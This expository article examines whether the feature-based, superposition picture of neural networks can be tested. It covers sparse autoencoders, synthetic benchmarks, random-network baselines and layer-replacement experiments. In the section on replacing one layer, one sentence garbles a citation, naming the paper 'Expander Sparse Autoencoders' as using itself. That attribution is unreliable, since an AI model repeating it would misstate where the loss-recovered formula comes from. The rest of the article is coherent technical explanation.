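# Tests that could falsify the feature-based picture of neural networks

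## What does the feature-based picture claim?

The feature-based picture is an account of how artificial neural networks hold and process information. According to it, the numbers inside a network are a blend of many simple signals, called features, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this patch of the image contains a curve", and only a few features are present at any moment. The picture took shape in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs, and much of the field's everyday practice depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims. The feature-based picture is awkward to falsify because the name covers several claims, and a result that refutes one may not refute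 the others.

### From neurons to directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set during training, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A language model does this for every token (a word or a piece of one), and many vision models do it for every patch of an image. The list of numbers at one layer for one token or patch is called an activation vector. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, a list of several thousand numbers is an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions, called activation space.

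The obvious place to look for meaning is the neuron, a single entry of the list, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and another that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they make the connections between neurons very hard to interpret. If a neuron with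 five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The way out that most of the field has taken is to look at directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, say two parts of one to one part of another, and a single neuron is just the mixture with one ingredient. There was older evidence that directions carry meaning. In the vectors that language software assigns to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had an arrow of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned observations like this into a general hypothesis, which comes to the following formula:

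x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, with only a few of the aⱼ different from zero.

Here x is the activation vector, each fⱼ is a unit vector, and aⱼ is how strongly feature j is active. A feature is a property that the network, on this view, represents as one direction in activation space and uses in its computation. Each aⱼ can depend on the input in an arbitrarily complicated way, as one would expect for a feature such as sarcasm, but x depends linearly on the strengths.

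To read off a feature, one takes the dot product of x with fⱼ, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This gives the distance that x extends along fⱼ. A neuron in the next layer does much the same with its inputs, so that layer can pick up a feature stored this way in a single step. Elhage and colleagues give this as one of their main theoretical reasons for expecting features to be directions.

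### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, since their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Superposition means using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The features then interfere with one another. For example, three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so activating one feature can change the reading of another.

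Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be arrows of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, so x = 2f₁. The readouts, which are the dot products of x with each arrow, are 2, −1 and −1. The first is correct, and a ReLU sets the other two to zero, as they should be. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

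If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU again removes the negative number, but each active feature appears at half its true strength because each lowers the other's readout. If all three features are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel, so x and all three readouts are zero.

This is why the picture requires features to be rarely active. Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 percent it kept all five, as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never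 stored more features than they had dimensions. Because Elhage and colleagues had put the features in themselves, they could call superposition the "ground truth" of these toy networks, rather than just a convenient interpretation. They also thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

How much interference matters depends on how a network reads its features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two properties that earlier writers often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that x is the weighted sum above. Linear accessibility means that one dot product per feature recovers its strength to within a small error. The triangle has the first property but not the second. When two features are on, their dot products are 0.5 each instead of 1. But anyone who knows that at least one feature is off can recover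 the true strengths by subtracting the lowest of the three dot products from all three and dividing by 1.5, which gives 1, 1 and 0.

For m possible features with at most k active at once, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues proved that if decoding must be linear, the number of dimensions needed grows almost as the square of k. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features then roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, although the total number of features can still be exponential in the dimension.

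### Sparse autoencoders

If a real network stores features in superposition, nobody has the list of directions to start from. The usual tool for finding one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each entry, aⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x + cⱼ), where the weights wⱼ and the offset cⱼ are learned. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = b + a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ. Training looks for the dictionary and the encoder that minimise, on average over a great many activation vectors,

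‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ).

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of x that the active entries leave out. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to keep the strengths low. In the triangle, the three arrows sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same vector, as do infinitely many other combinations. These combinations all have the same squared error, but the penalty is lowest for (1, 1, 0), whose strengths total 2, compared with 5 for (2, 2, 1).

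Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which is something the SAE has learned. Most of the literature calls latents "features", which hides the disputed question of whether a given latent is also a feature, meaning something the network itself has. The training objective cannot settle this question because it contains nothing about what the network goes on to do with x. Bricken and colleagues note this omission and use it to argue that a latent's effect on the output can serve as a separate check. A low training loss does not settle the question either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an unsupervised method cannot identify a unique decomposition without extra assumptions about structure.

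The method scales to larger models. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

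### Seven claims under one name

Taken by itself, the formula for x is nearly empty. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, repeats an observation by Leo Gao that a wide enough dictionary could simply hold one entry for each data point. The picture gets its content from claims about what the terms stand for, and at least seven of them usually travel together:

- Concepts are directions. Each concept has one arrow, the same for every input.
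- Strength is length. More of a concept means going further along the same arrow, with no change of meaning.
- Combination is addition. The vector for two concepts together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Few features are active at once.
- The list is complete. The features account for everything the network represents at that layer.
- Each feature has one meaning, and a person can understand it.
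- The network uses the features. Later layers respond to the strengths aⱼ, so changing a strength changes what follows.

The claim about directions is the oldest of these in its modern form. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions. They presented this as deliberately speculative, alongside Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, the third of which was badly wrong. Whether the claim about directions is true depends on what counts as a concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last and admitted that it was slightly circular. They also acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one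 chooses. This choice mattered in a case that Bricken and colleagues recall. Li and co-workers found what looked like features that were not directions, but Neel Nanda then described the same network with different variables, which were directions.

The claims that features add and scale are separate from those above. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add and scale. He cared much more about the second claim. He thought that features with several dimensions would require little change to most interpretability work, but that a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board". A definition can also include addition without scaling. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026)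 formalises the hypothesis as a sum of concept vectors in which each concept is either present or absent and has no strength.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) distils the 2022 work into a definition with three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, no two directions overlap by more than a small ε, and, for sparsity, at most k of the strengths are non-zero, where k is far below the number of directions. The definition gives no values for ε or k, so it does not specify how many active features would be too many. The count of under 300 active latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is limited evidence of sparsity because the SAE's training penalised activity. It shows that a sparse description exists at a certain level of accuracy, but does not by itself show that the network is sparse.

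Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a network's features for the sake of AI safety, because a complete list would be a large step towards being able to say that the network lacks certain mechanisms, such as one for deliberate deception. Templeton and colleagues called their own list incomplete. Olah's 2024 notes illustrate the gap with a dictionary of 13 million latents, which had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed that there were at least a hundred times more features, and thought most of them might be too rare for any dictionary to resolve. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that Anthropic never precisely defined a complete set. Without a definition, any missing feature can be treated as one that a bigger dictionary will find.

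The requirement that a feature have a single, understandable meaning is probably the easiest to give up. Smith calls it the monosemanticity assumption and treats it as independent of the rest. A network might store a counter for some internal loop as a direction and use it constantly, even though the counter matches nothing in the input or output text. Elhage and colleagues also allowed for this, with the example of a protein-folding model that might discover a chemical structure unknown to people. It is also unclear what counts as a single meaning, since "dog" may be one concept or a collection of breeds.

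The remaining claim is that the network uses its features. Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition in which people can say when each feature is active, each feature's downstream effects fit that description, and the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. They took no position on whether networks are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

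Suppose a network has one neuron for each pairing of colour and shape, such as red squares or red circles. Adding up the "red" neurons gives a direction that detects red very well, but the network itself may never do that addition. A 2023 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy case like this to argue that a researcher can read "red" out of a network that has no "red" feature. The reverse mistake is also possible. Smith describes a network that stores three colours and three shapes as six features, from which an overly large dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape.

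### The weak and the strong version

Smith, who works on language model interpretability, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the feature-based picture. In the weak version, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions, while in the strong version, all or nearly all of them are. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) states the strong version more strictly, as the hypothesis that all representations are one-dimensional lines, and then argues that some features have more dimensions.

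Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. More examples of directions add little support for the strong version, since researchers with a tool for finding directions will find them. He doubts the strong version mainly because a system can represent something without storing it in any variable. He calls this tacit representation, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it did better in a long search through possible continuations. Some variable presumably records the decision, but there may be none that records the reason for it.

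Researchers may not explicitly defend the strong version, and Smith grants that some may hold more careful views, but he objects that some research plans depend on it anyway. Combined with the claim that each feature has a single meaning, the strong version implies that a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network. The plan to list every feature and check each one for danger relies on this implication. The weak version is enough for showing that a particular network has a direction for deception, but certifying that a network contains nothing of the kind requires the strong version.

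## Which results would count against the picture, and which only against the tool?

The strong version covers all of a network's features, so one well-established exception would refute it. Establishing one is hard because researchers can't inspect a network's features directly. They inspect latents instead, and a prediction about latents assumes both that the network works by features and that the SAE has found them. Suppose a latent seems to stand for French text, but the network handles French just as well after the latent is removed. The network may have no direction for French, or it may have one that differs from the latent's direction. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis apart from the assumptions behind the instruments.

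Bayes' theorem gives a way to divide the blame:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the picture is true) / P(result if the picture is false).

How much a test result should change someone's confidence in the picture depends on how often the test fails when the picture is true and how often it succeeds when the picture is false. As an invented example, suppose someone is 50 percent confident in the picture, and an SAE-based test fails 95 percent of the time when the picture is false. If the test fails only 10 percent of the time when the picture is true, a failure should lower that person's confidence to about 10 percent. But if SAEs are so unreliable that the test fails 90 percent of the time even when the picture is true, a failure should lower it only to about 49 percent. Similarly, a success is weak evidence for the picture if the test would probably have succeeded even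 if the picture were false.

### Failures when the picture is true

The first of these can be studied with artificial data that fit the picture by construction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and used them as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these features, with random positive strengths. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with dictionaries of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

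The four SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep activity sparse. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a latent must exceed. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must also give usable reconstructions. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two arrows of length one, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

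When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the data, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction, but they recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. In a second, more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

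A defender of SAEs could object that the features were packed too tightly. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. With 20 features active at strength 1, these overlaps typically give each inactive feature a false reading of about 0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will read above 1, the correct value for an active feature. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the data have linear representation without linear accessibility. A real network that has to read its features in one step might not pack them this tightly. But TopK's near-perfect score in the even setting shows that the directions could be found.

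A second benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), avoids most of this objection. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and some could be active only when a broader one was, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers could detect the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974. (F1 combines the fraction of a detector's positive results that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The best SAE design reached only about 0.88. These SAEs had 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as realistic because SAEs for language models are probably also too small.

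Even the ranking of designs is unsettled. Matryoshka came closest to the true directions in that study, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last.

An SAE can learn the wrong features if it is allowed too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used an even simpler case, with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Two were active on average, and the first tended to occur alongside each of the others. An SAE allowed two active latents per input learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training pulled it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a piece of the first. This happens because an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by having one latent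 cover part of a second feature that often occurs with its own. When features tended to exclude each other, the latents took on negative pieces instead. For example, a latent for French poetry might also contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

In a larger example with 50 features, 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting error against the number of active latents, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They argue that most SAEs in common use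 have too low a limit. If so, many published failures may come from badly configured SAEs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from results like these in *SynthSAEBench* that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that concepts are directions. That is true of their artificial data, where the hypothesis holds because they built it in. The experiments support a weaker conclusion about real networks, that an SAE's failure is poor evidence against the picture, because SAEs also fail when the picture is true. They do not show that the picture is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real concepts may not all be linear, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

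### Successes when the picture is false

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. One of its examples uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because a random network still gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can learn which vectors go with praise.

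A method's score on a random network is a null baseline, the score it gets when the thing it claims to detect is absent. It estimates the denominator of the Bayes factor. If a method finds equally tidy, nameable features in trained and random networks, finding them is no evidence that the trained network uses features. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with real models, where SAEs with partly random components scored close to fully trained ones on several standard benchmarks.

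The picture could be false in many ways, and each calls for a different baseline. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, so a method that beats this baseline has picked up something from training. That might be directions, but it might also be curves, clusters or something without a name yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder alternatives, including resetting a single block of the network or using a half-trained copy. Generating data according to a particular rival and seeing how an SAE represents them would be more useful for separating the picture from that rival. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose this as future work, with curved features as one candidate, though they expect scoring SAEs on such data to be difficult.

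A test with a good baseline can still measure the wrong thing. If a classifier can read sentiment from a trained network far better than from a random one, the trained network has learned something about sentiment, but it may never use that information, as with the "red" neurons. Finding out requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### A picture that nothing could refute

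Besides blaming the picture for the tool's mistakes, we can make the opposite error of letting the picture become so flexible that no result counts against it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) criticizes the weak version of the hypothesis on these grounds. If only some features are claimed to be directions, a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of those features. The survey concludes that whether the hypothesis is true is not a well-defined question as it stands.

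Whether a result counts against the picture depends partly on what "feature" means, and researchers use the word in several incompatible ways. Much theoretical work takes features as given. In everyday use, a feature is a noticeable property of the input that a network represents and that researchers can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. In the most demanding use, features are the variables of the algorithm that the network actually runs, and the clear examples come from toy networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. A direction for French text could be a feature in the everyday sense but not in the demanding one, if strengthening it makes the network produce French but the network itself computes with finer variables. Evidence against the demanding claim would not refute the everyday claim, though the two are easy to confuse.

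In the comments under Smith's 2024 essay, one reader thought existing techniques could not tell whether the strong version of the picture was false or was true but with features people can't understand. Another asked what experiment could do so even in principle. Smith answered that a structure with a clear algorithmic function that didn't fit a description in terms of features would be strong counter-evidence. He cited the multi-dimensional features found by Engels and colleagues as evidence against at least the one-dimensional version, but admitted that someone could rescue that version by adding "epicycles".

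The second reader then asked whether a transformer's MLP layers, which are nonlinear, were already an obvious example. Smith replied that, according to the feature-based picture, an MLP layer approximately manipulates directions, and the rest of what it does behaves like noise. Researchers can test this claim by isolating the part of the computation that the features leave out and checking whether it affects the output. Smith has since written that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have said that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

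Researchers disagree about whether a refutation already exists, mostly because they are considering different claims. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though there were examples in small networks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models, but its version requires every feature to be linear, universal, scalable and disentangled, which makes it much easier to refute. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that lie along a direction but store a coordinate there, which would fit the one-dimensional definition but might violate the one based on adding and scaling.

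Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that counterexamples refuted the one-dimensional definition, and they treat Olah's 2024 version as a clarification. This change may be legitimate, because Olah's version also rules out some results. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their view may well be correct, but it is harder to contradict, because a test would require knowing which settings they mean and how large an error is acceptable.

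Critics can also be too flexible if they let a feature be any function of the activations instead of a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines this freedom using a method that matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network's activations, swaps those parts between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If nothing limits how the network may encode the variables, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. Restricting features to directions is therefore part of what makes the picture testable, and a rival theory needs a restriction of its own.

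### A prediction that could have failed

In the same comments, Smith noted that stronger versions of the picture seem to imply that a wide enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on one set of true features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since turned the idea into a theory with predictions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features out of M, whose directions are spread out enough that the strength of each feature can be recovered. They prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every vector exactly with at most K features each. Any smaller dictionary that describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K features on some input.

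Real SAEs are only approximate and probably too small. A second theorem covers this case. If the sparsity is right and the features don't occur together too rigidly, an undersized dictionary recovers the most common features first. Small dictionaries should therefore share many latents with larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share many with each other. Third, the theory predicts that when a broad latent in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE, the broad latent should come back when the dictionary gets larger still. Many researchers instead take this feature splitting as a sign that there is no fixed list of features to find.

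Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every one of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. The comparison figure was at most 15 percent, and typically about 1 percent, for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Splitting also went partly as predicted. A latent for text beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more active latents, which suggests that a sparsity setting had caused much of the splitting.

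These results make it harder to argue that SAE latents are arbitrary, but the test was less risky than it looks. The theory predicts that "many" latents will match without saying how many, so a 40 percent match might also have counted as a success. The comparison with principal components shows that similar texts alone don't explain the overlap, but it leaves open how much SAEs would agree on data made of clusters or curves, with no underlying list of features. If the dictionaries had disagreed, researchers could have blamed a wrong sparsity setting. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on activations from inside language models.

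### The tests and their escapes

The table below lists the main tests of the picture. Its last column gives the reply a defender could still make after a bad result. Experiments deserve the most weight when they rule out this reply in advance, for instance by first showing that the tool works on similar data with known features.

| Test | Claim at stake | Result that would refute the claim | Escape left open |
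|---|---|---|---|
| Replace activation vectors with an SAE's reconstructions and let the network continue | The list of features is complete | Outputs stay clearly worse, however large and well trained the dictionary | A better dictionary would close the gap |
| Remove a latent, or steer with it | The network uses its features | The output doesn't change even where the feature should matter most | The latent misses the true direction, or another pathway compensates |
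| Apply the same method to a random network, or use an SAE with random parts | The latents reflect something the network learned | None: a tie only cancels the method's scores as evidence | The score is too crude to show a real difference |
| Count the active latents on each input | Few features are active at once | Every accurate reconstruction needs a large share of the dictionary | The dictionary has mixed the true features together |
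| Look for concepts that lie on curves | Each concept is one direction | The network computes with positions on the curve, and separate directions predict its behaviour less well | The curve is a single feature with several dimensions, or many narrow features side by side |
| Scale a direction, or add two | Strength is length, and combination is addition | A longer arrow means something different, or a combination differs from the sum | The concept was never a feature, or the test left the range of activations the network normally has |
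| Compare dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data | There is one list to find | Well-tuned dictionaries agree no more than a suitable baseline | The sparsity setting was wrong |
| Run the same tests on another unit, such as neurons | Sparse feature directions are the best unit | The other unit predicts and controls the network better, with an equally simple description | The picture is still a useful approximation |

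## Do the features predict what the model outputs?

If a network computes with features, researchers who had a complete list of them should be able to discard everything else in the activation vectors and hardly change the network's predictions. They test this by replacing the real activations with SAE reconstructions and measuring how much worse the predictions get. They also test whether latents help to detect concepts in the input, especially in unfamiliar data, as they should if they match the concepts the network uses. SAEs have done worse than hoped on both tests, but much of the shortfall can be traced to the SAEs themselves.

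### Replacing one layer

In the replacement test, researchers run a language model on held-out text and replace each activation vector x at a chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. The remaining layers run as usual and give a probability for every possible next token. The score is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent, for the correct token.

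Many papers convert the loss into a percentage called "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses to compare SAE designs, gives the usual formula:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when every number at that layer is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't raise the loss at all, and a negative score means it raises the loss more than zeroing the layer does.

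Zeroing a layer in the middle of a model ruins its predictions, which makes it a weak baseline. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 with the layer zeroed and 2.5 with the SAE. Then the SAE has recovered (12.0 − 2.5) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 95 percent, of the loss. But the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5 to 8.2 percent. Language models need more and more training compute for each further reduction in loss, so lowering it by half a nat can take a great deal of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.25 nats, for example, the model with the SAE would predict no better than one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

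Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed reporting this compute equivalent instead. They inserted an SAE with 16 million latents at a late layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by the usual formula, but the resulting loss was the same as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Critics who tried to convert other published scores at the time guessed that most SAEs would fall between 1 and 10 percent, though few papers gave the numbers needed to check.

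Calculating the compute equivalent requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute, which is hard to obtain for most models. A GPT-4 with a damaged layer also needn't behave like a smaller GPT-4 with the same average loss, because it might lose one ability completely and keep the rest. Still, the conversion shows that recovering 98 percent of the loss is far from recovering 98 percent of what the model has learned.

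Variance explained, the other common score, can also make an SAE look better than it is, as Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous at certain tokens. Variance gives large values a lot of weight, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9 percent of it, and an SAE that reconstructs this direction will score almost perfectly. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

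Some of the added loss is easy to remove. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, which reduced the rise in loss by up to 44 percent. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) kept the standard training but added a penalty for changes in the model's output during the last few percent of it, which closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss. Several other kinds of fine-tuning helped about as much, but their gains didn't add up when combined, so they were probably all correcting the same error. None of these fixes required a different theory of what activations are made of, so at least this share of the gap came from the SAE.

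A lower loss doesn't guarantee better latents, however. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs improved on some benchmarks of latent quality and got worse on others. An SAE trained on the model's output can learn any latents that reproduce that output, whether or not the network computes it that way. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* reports SAEs trained this way for every layer of a small model, each of which raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats with only about ten active latents. The same problem makes this result hard to interpret. It shows that a very sparse code can sometimes carry almost everything the later layers need, but it would be stronger evidence for the feature-based picture if the same latents also passed tests they had not been trained on.

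### Replacing many layers

An SAE describes what the network represents at one layer, but not how the network computed it. To describe the computation, researchers usually use transcoders. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output from a few active latents, so it can replace the layer. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a "replacement model" that does much of its computation with latents.

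In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder had 10 million latents. With every MLP layer replaced, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts.

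The prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Small errors also build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently left the top token unchanged 96 percent of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 50 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with fairly accurate transcoders at each layer, but it still counts against using the replacement model as a complete account of the original.

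Later replications have given similar results. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best cross-layer transcoder reached 59 percent token accuracy with 79 active latents, and Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still gives about 50 percent for full replacement. Much higher scores are possible on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network matched the original on 98.7 percent of tokens. But the comparison used a small set of prompts from the memory tasks under study, so it is weak evidence of how the replacement would do on text in general.

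Transcoders also do well when they have to capture less of a model's computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used them to capture only what changed in a model's MLP layers when it was trained to reason. The base model disagreed with the reasoning model about the top token 39.2 percent of the time. Giving it all of the reasoning model's weights outside the MLP layers reduced this to 28.5 percent. Adding sparse adapters reduced it to 13.6 percent with an average of 0.1 active latents, and to 9.2 percent with ten. Retraining the MLP layers without sparsity reduced it to 8.5 percent. This is good evidence that the change can be described sparsely, though the much larger computation that the two models share stayed in its original form.

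The pattern in image models is similar. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced its last few MLP layers, but got worse when they replaced all the layers for all the patches. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The new images kept the originals' composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The dictionary may have the common features and lack the rare ones, or the network may handle fine detail in some way other than through features.

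None of these tests covers the whole network, because they leave the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged. Transcoders may not even be the best sparse description of the MLP layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how closely transcoders and a selection of the network's own neurons matched an MLP layer's response to small changes in its input. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, the transcoders' cosine similarity to that response was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons'.

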